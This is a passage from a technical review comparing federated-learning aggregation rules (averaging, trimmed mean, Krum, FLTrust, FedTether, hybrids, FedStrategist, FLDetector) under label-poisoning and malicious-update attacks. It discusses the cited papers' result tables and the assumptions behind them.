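$$(p_k-\mathbf{1}[b=k])\,a ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[b=k]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The label decides only which class has 1 subtracted from its probability. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label, and so does a client's average over all its images. One mislabelling client in ten can therefore shift the average for any weight by at most 0.2.

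A client that controls its software or its inputs can send −29 instead, but the theorem excludes both kinds of client. Controlling the inputs is enough because multiplying the pixel values by 1,000 raises the limit by the same factor.

The same limit applies to honest gradients, and $\xi$ approaches it as clients' data become more different. With nine honest clients and ten classes, if each honest client holds one class that no other honest client has, $\xi$ is at least 0.8 times the length of the longest average image. $\xi$ is then on the same scale as $A$. With IID data, $\xi$ is close to zero while $A$ is not, so in theory robust rules are the better choice.

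The proof covers only softmax regression. In experiments with small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, $A$ stayed bounded during training and was close to $\xi$ when each client held a single class.

### Tests with one mislabelling client

The 2025 extension of *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* also covers noisy gradients and client momentum, and reports more experiments. In one set of these, ten clients trained a small network on MNIST, and one of them flipped the labels of some share of its images. The comparison included LFighter, a defence against label flipping that clusters the clients' gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster. The table gives test accuracies for some of the settings.

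| Dirichlet α | Labels flipped | Averaging | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.03 | none | 94.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| 0.03 | 80% | 91.6 | 78.7 | 86.8 | 80.2 | 83.1 |
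| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

At $\alpha=0.01$, averaging was the best rule for every share of flipped labels. Even with all of the attacker's labels flipped, it did better than the trimmed mean did with no attack. At $\alpha=5$, the rules were within a point of one another and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so their order is weak evidence that any one of them is better.

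Averaging came first in 21 of the 36 settings tested, including all six without flipped labels and 15 of the 30 with an attack. It lost some of the others by wide margins. With all labels flipped, LFighter beat it by 11 points at both $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.03$. A client with all its labels wrong probably stands out enough for LFighter to remove it, whereas under partial flipping, honest clients with unusual data stand out more than the attackers.

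The researchers also gave each client a single class, so the attacker held the only training images of its class. Even with a perfect defence, the model could not have learned that class, which explains at least part of why every rule did worse than training without an attack. Averaging was still the best rule on this split, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the trimmed mean failed. Averaging generally kept its lead when two or three of the ten clients were attackers.

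Averaging can be the best rule and still be unsafe. In the MNIST example from Fung and colleagues, two fake clients with wrong labels made the undefended model misread nearly every 1 as a 7. Misreading one of the ten digits has little effect on a bound on average error, but it could matter a great deal to someone who depends on that digit.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to networks without a server, where each client combines its own model with its neighbours'. A robust rule must then tolerate the share of attackers in each neighbourhood. If one client in ten is an attacker, a client with two neighbours may face one attacker among the three models it combines. The error bound for weighted averaging depends on the share of attackers in the whole network, so averaging can do better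 when the network is sparse and the clients' data differ enough. In an MNIST test with one attacker among ten clients, averaging did well on two differently shaped networks, while five robust rules did worse than averaging on one of them.

### Many clients and few attackers

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) made a different case for averaging in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They argued that tests with 20% to 50% malicious clients were unrealistic for systems such as Google's keyboard, which had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. They thought an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1% of clients, or control the updates of at most 0.01%.

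Their argument rests on cost. To control updates, an attacker has to either buy and modify phones at about $25 each or rent or build a large botnet, then avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million before other expenses. An insider who could reach a tenth of all clients would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against a compromised server.

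They tested label flipping, ALIE, two attacks that optimise the malicious update against the rule in use, and a new attack that trains the model to do worse and then scales the result to get past the rule. The simulations had 34,000 clients for FEMNIST, 5,000 for a dataset of shopping records called Purchase and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, with 25 or 50 clients drawn per round. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies for plain averaging:

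| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Malicious updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

A later section of the paper gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for malicious updates. Either way, averaging did far better than it does in tests with 5 attackers among 20 clients.

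I would expect the malicious-update column to flatter averaging, though, because of how the paper measures accuracy.

Each score is the best accuracy reached in any round. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200, and the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is about 92%. Under averaging, the attacker can multiply its update by as much as $10^{20}$, and Shejwalkar and colleagues state that one such update ruins the model. A run ruined in round 200 is still scored on its best accuracy before then, so the small losses probably reflect how late the first attacker arrived. The measure suits an operator who notices the collapse and restores an earlier model, but it is weak evidence about a model left to train unattended.

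Drawing more clients per round also removes much of the protection, because each round is more likely to include an attacker. The paper notes that real systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, about 39% of rounds would include an attacker even if only 0.01% of clients were attackers.

Norm clipping did much better. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that with 1% of clients malicious, clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, clipping lost less than 5 points and the other two lost nothing. Clipping takes about as much computation as averaging and far less than Multi-Krum.

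Limiting dataset size was enough to protect plain averaging from poisoned data. The strongest label-flipping attacks gave each malicious client 20,000 to 50,000 examples, while an honest client had about 20 to 50. With malicious datasets capped at 100 times the honest average, the attacks had almost no effect on averaging for FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

### Disputed compromise rates

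Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) argue in *Fake or Compromised?* that no single rate of malicious clients fits every system. (Houmansadr also co-wrote the earlier paper.) They accept a rate below 1% for well-protected apps, where an attacker must take over real devices. But on a platform with weak checks, an attacker can run many fake clients on one computer using free phone emulators, and these could make up more than 10% of all clients. An attacker could also take over a few real devices and use their data to make the fake clients more convincing.

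Shejwalkar and colleagues anticipated fake clients and argued that a provider facing millions of them should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. That is reasonable advice for Google, but a small company building on someone else's platform may have no identity checks to fix.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree that it is implausible for 20% to 50% of clients to be malicious, but they treat 1% to 10% as practical. That range is 100 to 1,000 times the rate that Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed for malicious updates. With 100 clients and ten drawn per round, a single attacker takes part in a tenth of all rounds. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that, with plain averaging, attacks were less stable and often weaker under their practical settings than under idealised ones. They excluded attacks that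 scale up the malicious update, arguing that a practical attacker would avoid such visible damage, but an attacker who only wants to break the model has no reason to avoid it.

None of the three papers measures what share of clients attackers control in a real system. Their figures are judgements about cost and access, and they differ partly because the papers consider different systems. In a federation of ten hospitals, a single malicious hospital would make the share 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professional maintenance make malicious updates unlikely in such a federation, which is a reason to expect no attackers there.

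Most operators have not deliberately chosen between averaging and a robust rule. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, of which 11 offer no robust rule. The other three offer Krum, Bulyan or both.

### One very large fault

The arguments about cost apply only to deliberate attacks. A software bug or corrupted memory can make a phone send an enormous update without anyone paying for it, and one such update is enough to ruin a plain average.

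Defenders also rarely know that an attacker can change only labels. This assumption is most plausible when the operator can verify that clients run the official training software and that users supply only labels. In the spam example, users can also write emails, so they control some of the inputs. If the server gives more weight to larger datasets, users can gain influence by adding examples. The operator would have to limit input values and dataset sizes before the theorem's assumptions came close to holding.

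### When a robust rule costs more than it saves

A robust rule lowers expected accuracy if the accuracy it loses without an attack, weighted by the chance of no attack, exceeds the accuracy it gains under attack, weighted by the chance of one. In the MNIST tests at $\alpha=0.01$, the trimmed mean scored 14 points below averaging without an attack and also scored below it at every level of label flipping, so averaging is the better choice there however likely such an attack is. The choice is less clear for LFighter at $\alpha=0.03$, which scored 9 points below averaging without an attack, 11 points above it when all labels were wrong, and 8 points below it when 80% were wrong.

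Averaging is the better choice when honest clients differ enough that a robust rule would substantially reduce accuracy, and when something other than the rule limits what a bad client can send. Without such a limit, averaging can still be reasonable if bad updates are very rare and the operator can detect a ruined model and restore an earlier one. When clients are similar, a robust rule may reduce accuracy by a percentage point or less, so even a small chance of a very large fault can justify using the robust rule.

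Norm clipping with a high threshold often removes the need to choose between plain averaging and a robust rule. If the threshold is above the length of every honest update, the result without an attack is exactly the plain average. In the CIFAR-10 simulation by Shejwalkar and colleagues, averaging and norm clipping both scored 86.6% without attackers, compared with 84.2% for the coordinate-wise median and 46.9% for Krum. Clipping also limits the damage from a faulty client. With ten clients and a threshold three times the typical honest length, one faulty client can contribute at most 0.3 times the typical length to the average. The operator still has to lower the threshold as gradients shrink, and an attacker who stays below it can keep pushing the model in the same direction every round.

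## Do newer rules, trusted data or combinations win everywhere?

The proof that no rule dominates applies only to rules that use just the current round's updates. Some newer defences also use clean data on the server, a record of earlier rounds or extra replies from clients, so the proof does not apply to them directly. Others run several rules and choose among the results. The papers proposing these defences often report that the new defence does best overall, but many of their tables include conditions in which an older rule did as well or better.

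### A clean dataset on the server

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small clean dataset of its own, called the root dataset. By default it has 100 examples. Each round then has four extra steps:

1. The server trains on the root dataset exactly as a client would, which gives it an update $x_0$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_i$ between each client update $x_i$ and $x_0$, and replaces negative values with zero. The result is the client's trust score.
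3. It rescales every client update to the length of $x_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

The aggregate is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0,c_j)}\sum_i \max(0,c_i)\,\frac{\lVert x_0\rVert}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\,x_i .$$

A reversed update gets a trust score of zero regardless of its length or how many clients send it, so FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority. It still needs the clients' updates, because a model trained only on the root dataset reached 79% accuracy on non-IID MNIST, compared with 95% for FLTrust. When Cao and colleagues kept negative trust scores instead of setting them to zero, accuracy fell to 72% without any attack and to about 10% under most attacks. When they left out the rescaling, a scaled-up backdoor attack reduced accuracy to 6%.

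FLTrust was tested on six datasets with 20% of clients malicious and one local step per round. Under untargeted attacks, its accuracy was at most 4 percentage points below that of plain averaging without an attack. The backdoor attack succeeded on at most 3% of triggered inputs. On non-IID MNIST, FLTrust withstood some attacks even when 90% of clients were malicious.

But FLTrust did not win every comparison. On CIFAR-10 without attackers, plain averaging reached 84% accuracy and FLTrust 82%. On a set of medical tissue images under the backdoor attack, the coordinate-wise median had higher accuracy than FLTrust (89% against 86%) and a lower attack success rate (1% against 3%). These gaps are small and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs, but DnC's leads over FLTrust in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that FLTrust is not always best.

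The formula also suggests a better attack than reversing the update, which is to send one at an angle to the server's. If the angle is $\theta$, the malicious update's weight is proportional to $\cos\theta$, and its sideways push on the aggregate per unit of weight is proportional to $\sin\theta$. Ignoring its effect on the total weight, the attacker does most damage at 45 degrees, where its trust score is 0.71. Honest clients may score much lower. In the earlier example with noisy gradients and one local step, two honest updates had a typical similarity of 0.09, so an attacker that knew the server's update could outweigh seven honest clients.

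Cao and colleagues tested an attack designed for FLTrust, in which the attacker knew the server's update. It started from an attack optimised against the trimmed mean and searched for a more damaging one. At the default settings, FLTrust's accuracy was the same under both attacks on all six datasets, to the nearest percentage point. Either FLTrust left little to exploit or the search was too weak. The search may have been weak because it estimated each step from a single random direction, in models that could have more than 100,000 parameters. However, it found much stronger attacks when the root dataset was biased. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

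### A small, biased or missing root dataset

To test the effect of biased root data, Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the 100 root examples from one class. There are ten classes, so a share of 10% means no bias. The table gives FLTrust's accuracy, converted from the error rates in the paper.

| Test | 10% from one class | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-IID MNIST, no attack | 95 | 94 | 92 | 89 |
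| Non-IID MNIST, attack designed for Krum | 95 | 92 | 88 | 14 |
| Non-IID MNIST, attack designed for FLTrust | 94 | 92 | 87 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 82 | 82 | 79 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, attack designed for FLTrust | 80 | 73 | 32 | 10 |

Moderate bias in the root dataset did little harm on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, a root dataset with 80% of its examples from one class ruined the model even though every client was honest. The server's update then mainly pushes the model towards predicting that class, so clients whose updates do the same get higher trust scores. An honest client with classes that are rare in the root dataset may get a score near zero, much as Krum discards the update of a client with unusual data.

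The size of the root dataset mattered less in these tests. On non-IID MNIST, 100 examples were enough, and using 500 helped only slightly. But MNIST has only ten classes. With 100 equally common classes, a random draw of 100 examples would miss about 37 classes.

Theory gives little reassurance about such small datasets. Cao and colleagues proved that FLTrust ends within a bounded distance of the best model for any number of attackers, but the proof assumes a convex problem and draws the root data and all clients' data from the same distribution. The bound contains the factor

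$$\sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2}{|D_0|}}\sqrt{d\log 6+\log(3/\delta)},$$

where $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples, $d$ the number of parameters, $\sigma_1$ a measure of gradient noise and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. With 100 examples and 100,000 parameters, this comes to about $60\,\sigma_1$. The guarantee is therefore too loose to explain the good results with neural networks.

FLTrust cannot run without a root dataset. A company that makes a phone keyboard can ask its employees to type examples, as Google did, but a group of hospitals may have no patient data that it can lawfully put on the server. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root data.

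### A zone without penalties

FedTether needs no trusted data and no estimate of the number of attackers. Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, designed it to behave like plain averaging until an update clearly stands out. The server first takes the coordinate-wise median $m$ of the updates and computes each client's squared distance from it, $e_i=\lVert x_i-m\rVert^2$. It then converts the distances into scores,

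$$z_i=\frac{e_i-\operatorname{median}(e)}{s},$$

where $s$ is 1.48 times the median absolute deviation of the distances, or half of $\operatorname{median}(e)$ if that is larger. (The median absolute deviation is the median gap between the values and their own median.) Finally, the server multiplies each client's usual weight by

$$\gamma_i=\exp\big(-2\max(0,\,z_i-3)\big).$$

A client with a score of 3 or less keeps its full weight, and above 3 the weight falls quickly. If every client scores 3 or less, the result is exactly the plain average.

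For the five updates 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and −29, the median is 0.9, and FedTether gives the attacker's −29 a weight of effectively zero. But the honest client that sent 1.4 has a score of 3.5, which cuts its weight to about a third, so FedTether returns 0.92 instead of the honest clients' average of 1.0. Without the attacker, it returns 0.90 for the four honest updates, so it does not always reduce to averaging when every client is honest.

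Using only one parameter exaggerates this problem, because random noise over many parameters tends to put honest updates at similar distances from the median. Lasting differences between clients' data do not even out in this way. In the earlier example, seven honest clients send 0 and three send 10, so the median distance is zero and the zone has almost no width. The three clients therefore lose all their weight, and FedTether returns 0, as Krum and both medians do.

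Al-Masri tested FedTether on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious, and a Dirichlet split with $\alpha=0.3$. The version described here reached 68.5% accuracy under a form of ALIE, 60.0% under sign flipping and 72.4% under large random noise. The geometric median tied with it under sign flipping and noise, and plain averaging tied with it under ALIE, but no other rule did well under all three attacks. In a larger test under ALIE, with 50 clients and 20 drawn per round, FedTether scored 60% and plain averaging 61%, a difference well within the spread between runs.

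This makes FedTether a strong candidate for a default against crude faults, but Al-Masri varied the type of attack only on CIFAR-10 with three attackers. The tests left out label flipping, IPM, copied updates and backdoors. The ALIE attackers were also weaker than those of Baruch and colleagues, because they didn't coordinate or observe other clients' updates.

Al-Masri tested no adaptive or colluding attackers. An adaptive attacker would keep its score below 3, where it has as much influence as under plain averaging. Since $s$ is at least half the median squared distance, such an attacker can always be up to 1.6 times as far from the median as a typical client. Al-Masri argues that this does limited harm, because an update scoring below 3 is no further from the median than an unusual honest one. That may hold for a single attacker in a single round, but Baruch and colleagues' attack does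 damage through many small shifts in the same direction, and a colluding group could also move the median from which FedTether measures distance.

### Learned weights and earlier rounds

Another approach is to learn how much weight each client should have. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(w)$$

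over both the model $w$ and the clients' weights $p_i$, where $L_i$ is the model's error on client $i$'s data. The weights add up to one, none may exceed a cap $t$, and at most $s$ of them may be above zero.

In each round, the server collects gradients and uses the current weights to build a trial model. It sends this model to the clients, which return their error on it and a new gradient. The server then gives each client the score

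$$p_i+\beta\big(\alpha\langle x_i,\hat g\rangle-\hat L_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the client's original gradient, $\hat g$ the weighted average of the new gradients, $\hat L_i$ the error the client reported, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. It keeps the $s$ clients with the highest scores and adjusts their weights to meet the cap. A client therefore gains weight if its gradient agrees with the group's and if it reports a low error.

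An attacker can report an error of zero. Parsa and colleagues allow for false reports in their analysis and prove that training still ends in a neighbourhood of the optimum. The cap also limits how much weight any one client can gain. The method needs two exchanges of messages per update, but they argue that faster learning makes up for much of the extra communication.

They report that their method consistently beats existing defences under five attacks on two datasets, especially when clients' data differ greatly and many clients are malicious. Plain averaging can still do better when every client is honest. If the server expects $f$ attackers and sets $s=n-f$ and $t=1/(n-f)$, the method must drop $f$ clients and weight the rest equally, whether or not anyone attacks. In the seven-and-three example, if the server expects two attackers and each client's error is half the squared distance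 from its ideal value, the three unusual clients report the highest errors, so the method drops two of them in the first round. The result is 1.25, while the honest mean is 3. Raising the cap $t$ allows unequal weights, but the objective still favours clients whose data the model already fits.

SpectralKrum, by Tripathi and colleagues, uses past rounds instead of extra replies. It assumes that honest training moves the model mainly along a few directions, which the server can estimate from its earlier aggregates. It applies Krum to the part of each update that lies along those directions and rejects updates that extend too far outside them. The rule was competitive against attacks that steer the model in a particular direction, but it gave little advantage under label flipping and MinMax. Those malicious updates lie along largely the same directions as honest ones, so the filter struggles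 to tell them apart. An attacker may also have already influenced the earlier aggregates, which would make the estimated directions less reliable.

### Choosing the rule with the best validation score

If different rules win under different conditions, the server could try them all and keep the best result. Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*. They first compared plain averaging, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean in 496 configurations, running each configuration ten times. The data were Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and brain scans from six medical centres, and the tests covered four attacks and four kinds of accidental data fault.

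The best rule depended on both the attack and the dataset. Under untargeted attacks, Krum had the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 51%, and the median had the highest on Fashion MNIST, at 58%. Krum was best or statistically tied for best in 57% of the tests on those two datasets. On the brain scans, the trimmed mean and the median were each best or statistically tied for best in 86% of the tests, while Krum's accuracy varied by 15 points between runs. Plain averaging was generally the best choice against label flipping when clients' data differed.

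Most data faults did little harm. The exception was a fault that copied examples of one class and labeled them as another. It reduced plain averaging to 46% accuracy on the brain scans, which have only two classes, while the median and the trimmed mean resisted it well.

Eslami Abyane and colleagues then built an ensemble that applies all four rules in every round and keeps the aggregate with the highest accuracy on validation data. They compared it with the individual rules in 12 tests. The ensemble was best or statistically tied for best in nine tests (75%), compared with four each for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and three for plain averaging. The table gives the accuracies for the six tests on CIFAR-10.

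| Attack | Malicious clients | Averaging | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 10% | 74.6 | 49.5 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 73.3 |
| Label flipping | 30% | 66.8 | 41.0 | 54.1 | 59.0 | 64.9 |
| Label flipping | 50% | 36.4 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 31.8 | 60.5 |
| Sign flipping | 10% | 10.0 | 61.0 | 71.0 | 10.0 | 72.1 |
| Sign flipping | 30% | 10.0 | 60.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 59.8 |
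| Sign flipping | 50% | 10.0 | 59.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The ensemble had the best average, and against label flipping by half the clients it beat every individual rule by at least 24 points. Switching between rules can therefore work better than using any one of them throughout. But when half the clients flipped signs, the ensemble fell to chance while Krum reached 59%, even though the ensemble could have chosen Krum in every round. This is probably because an untrained model scores about 10% whichever rule the server uses, so validation accuracy is a poor way to choose between rules in the first rounds. One bad choice in those rounds could let in a reversed update, which the attackers had multiplied by ten, and damage the model too badly for it to recover.

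Clients can choose attacks that the validation data doesn't reveal, even though they cannot change that data. For example, Eslami Abyane and colleagues state that their ensemble does not apply to backdoors with an unknown trigger. Training with the ensemble also took about 50% longer.

### Hybrid defences with and without trusted data

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, extended the idea to newer rules and to attackers who mix or change methods. One version of their hybrid defence tries each available rule in every round and keeps the result with the lowest error on 100 examples held by the server. The other version, which needs no such data, runs each rule separately and passes the outputs to a final rule. The default final rule is FreqFed, which groups updates by their low-frequency components and averages the largest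 group.

In tests with 30 clients, every individual rule collapsed in at least one setting, but neither version of the hybrid did. The hybrids lost less than 10 points of accuracy on average across the attacks on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. The benefit was clearest when attackers used different methods at once. FreqFed alone withstood a backdoor attack and IPM when each was used separately, but it failed when half of the attackers used each. The hybrids did better than every individual rule in that test.

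Neither hybrid won every test against a fixed attack. Under MinMax on CIFAR-10, the version with trusted data could do worse than the one without. Yue and colleagues suggest this may come from reusing the same 100 examples every round. The version without trusted data is vulnerable when several of the earlier rules fail in the same way, because its final rule receives only one vector from each earlier rule and the failed rules' outputs may form the largest group.

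Yue and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for the hybrids. It searches for a much less accurate model close to the one the server would otherwise reach, without using the unusual lengths, reversed signs or added noise that the hybrids' rules detect. With 30% to 50% of clients malicious, it lowered the hybrids' accuracy by 5 to 15 points more than the other attacks did. A wider choice of rules therefore protected the server from attacks aimed at a single rule, but not from one aimed at the whole set.

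The hybrids took 1.3 to 1.6 seconds per aggregation on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.3 seconds for Krum. The server could reduce this time by running the rules in parallel.

### Learning when to switch

FedStrategist tries to predict which rule will work before applying it. Haque, Kamal and Hossain (2025), in *FedStrategist*, used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which option pays best in which situation. It looks at three statistics of the updates: how much their lengths vary, how similar their directions are on average, and the length of their mean. It then picks plain averaging, the median or Krum, and receives the reward

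$$\text{change in validation accuracy}-\lambda\times\text{cost of the rule}.$$

The costs are 0.1 for averaging, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum. FedStrategist reports outperforming any single rule across diverse scenarios, but the final accuracies in its tables show this less clearly. All three tests used CIFAR-10, with 5 of 20 clients malicious. One attack made malicious updates five times too long, and the other gave them the average length of honest updates.

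| Data split and attack | Averaging | Median | Krum | FedStrategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.1$, long updates | 20.17 | 27.38 | 10.00 | 28.73 |
| $\alpha=0.5$, normal-length updates | 39.43 | 33.25 | 21.41 | 38.82 |
| $\alpha=10$, long updates | 43.29 | 44.39 | 39.97 | 44.31 |

FedStrategist came first in one test and just behind the best single rule in the other two. The 0.08-point gap in the last row is effectively a tie. Haque and colleagues describe Krum as the clear champion in that setting, but it finished last. Staying close to the best rule in all three tests is still useful. FedStrategist's largest regret was 0.6 points, compared with 6 for the median and 9 for averaging.

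The test with normal-length updates is weaker evidence that FedStrategist switches rules intelligently. FedStrategist chose plain averaging in 94% of rounds, so it scored about the same as averaging. Haque and colleagues call the averaged model compromised despite its higher accuracy, and describe FedStrategist as the safer choice. But they do not measure any hidden damage, and FedStrategist would share most of it because it almost always used averaging too.

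FedStrategist also presents $\lambda$ as a parameter that makes the system more cautious as it increases. The reward formula implies the opposite, because a higher $\lambda$ penalises the robust rules more than averaging. Changing $\lambda$ had almost no effect in the tests, where the system chose averaging in 92% of rounds at $\lambda=0.1$ and in 94% at every higher setting.

An attacker can influence all three statistics by changing the updates it sends. If it matches the length of honest updates, variation in length no longer reveals the attack. Colluding clients can also make their updates more or less similar to one another. Haque and colleagues left attacks on several statistics at once to future work. The reward is harder to manipulate directly, but it requires validation data on the server and doesn't detect backdoors.

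### Hiding the rule from clients

Many of the strongest attacks depend on knowing the server's rule. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a server that keeps its rule secret. Hiding one fixed rule gives limited protection, because attackers can try different attacks and see which works. Attackers can even identify Krum, because it moves the model in exactly the direction of the one client update it selects.

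Zhao and colleagues instead draw a rule at random each round from a hidden set. Suppose there are two rules and two attacks, with the following accuracy losses:

| Attack | Loss under rule 1 | Loss under rule 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 36 | 23 |

If the server always uses the same rule and the attacker knows it, the loss is 40 points with rule 1 and 36 with rule 2. If the server picks between them at random each round, an attacker who knows both rules chooses attack A and causes an average loss of 30. An attacker who knows neither rule and picks an attack at random causes an average loss of 26.5. Most of the gain in this example comes from the server's random choice, and the rest comes from secrecy. An attacker who happens to choose A without knowing the rules still causes an average loss of 30.

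Losses from different rounds don't always average out. Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected aggregate points the right way if the server draws attack-resistant rules often enough. If a failing rule moves the model backwards three times as far as a successful rule moves it forwards, successful rules must make up more than 75% of draws. Adding a weak rule to the set can therefore make the defence worse, even though it makes the server less predictable.

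They tested the idea on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan in the hidden set. Random hidden selection did better against attacks tailored to a particular rule than any of the four rules used openly, or than random selection from a set that the attackers knew. It did about as well as the fixed rules against attacks that don't depend on the rule, such as label flipping and ALIE. Only 2.5% to 10% of the 200 clients were malicious, so these results are weak evidence about federations where attackers are more common.

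Random selection adds almost no computation, but the rules in the set still reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Zhao and colleagues got better results by favouring rules whose output resembled an update computed on trusted data. That version needs a clean, representative dataset on the server, as FLTrust does.

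## How should a practitioner choose a defence?

The simplest method is to pick the rule that performed best in a published test, but this works only if the test resembled the system the rule has to protect. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers tested defences in 50 papers.

| Choice made in the tests | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST as the only dataset | about 30% |
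| IID data | about 50% |
| FedSGD as the training algorithm | about 40% |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% |
| Large populations, with a few clients drawn per round | 24% |
| Results for individual clients | 4% |

The 30% figure for MNIST is probably too high. The appendix lists only six of the 50 papers as using MNIST alone, which is 12%. Roughly 35 used it alone or with other datasets, so 30% may be MNIST's share of all the datasets in the review.

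These choices can make a weak defence look strong. A model trained on MNIST often stays accurate under attack whichever rule the server uses, so high accuracy there is weak evidence for the rule. According to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), most studies still use one non-IID split of an image dataset, although the same defence can behave very differently on another split.

Accuracy without an attack doesn't show how hard a data split is to defend. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on Fashion MNIST with a Dirichlet split and a grouped split, which sorts clients into one group per class and gives each group extra examples of its class, so clients within a group hold similar data. At the strongest skew they tested, accuracy without an attack was 86% on the Dirichlet split and 84% on the grouped one. Under an attack tailored to the trimmed mean, it fell to 59% on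 the Dirichlet split but only to 75% on the grouped one. Honest updates are more scattered under the Dirichlet split, which leaves more room for malicious ones.

### Three defences tested again

Khan and colleagues also repeated the tests of three defences under harder conditions. They tested the first, the trimmed mean, with 20% of clients malicious and FedAvg as the training algorithm. The tailored attack lowered accuracy by two points or less on MNIST but by about 50% on CIFAR-10.

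The training algorithm also affected how much damage the attack did. In an earlier published test on MNIST, which used 2,000 rounds of FedSGD, the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. With FedAvg, the model reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered this only to 96%. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to faster training, which gives attackers less time. That may be true for this attack, but sign flipping did more damage with FedAvg than with FedSGD in the Blades tests described earlier.

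The second defence, FLDetector, tries to identify malicious clients and remove them. It predicts each client's next update from the previous one:

$$\hat x_i^{\,t}=x_i^{\,t-1}+H\,(w_t-w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the model in round $t$ and $H$ is an estimate of how gradients change as the model moves. Clients whose updates keep differing from the prediction get high suspicion scores, and the server removes the group with the higher scores. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, FLDetector found every malicious client and flagged no honest ones, even after Khan and colleagues added slight noise to the images or labels. On FEMNIST, where each client has one person's handwriting, it missed every malicious client.

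They then designed an adaptive attack. A malicious client works out what FLDetector will predict and sends that prediction plus a harmful vector, whose length equals the average prediction error. Its error is then about as large as an honest client's. When 20% of clients were malicious and training used FedAvg, FLDetector missed all of the malicious clients on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and FEMNIST, and 67% on CIFAR-10. With FedSGD on Fashion MNIST, it caught 70% of the attackers but also removed 62% of the honest clients.

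Published guides to choosing a defence can miss such failures. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review with a selection table, recommends FLDetector against backdoors when data are IID, based on published results in which it cut a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97% to zero. The review advises caution with non-IID data. Khan and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, so their results don't directly contradict the recommendation. But neither the recommendation nor the published results cover an attacker who knows that the server uses FLDetector.

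The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack. The server stores every client's update from every round. After identifying the malicious clients, it repeats the training without them, estimating most of the remaining clients' updates from the stored ones and requesting exact updates only occasionally. On MNIST, this raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the 92% reached without an attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models were still 11 and 19 percentage points less accurate than models trained without an attack.

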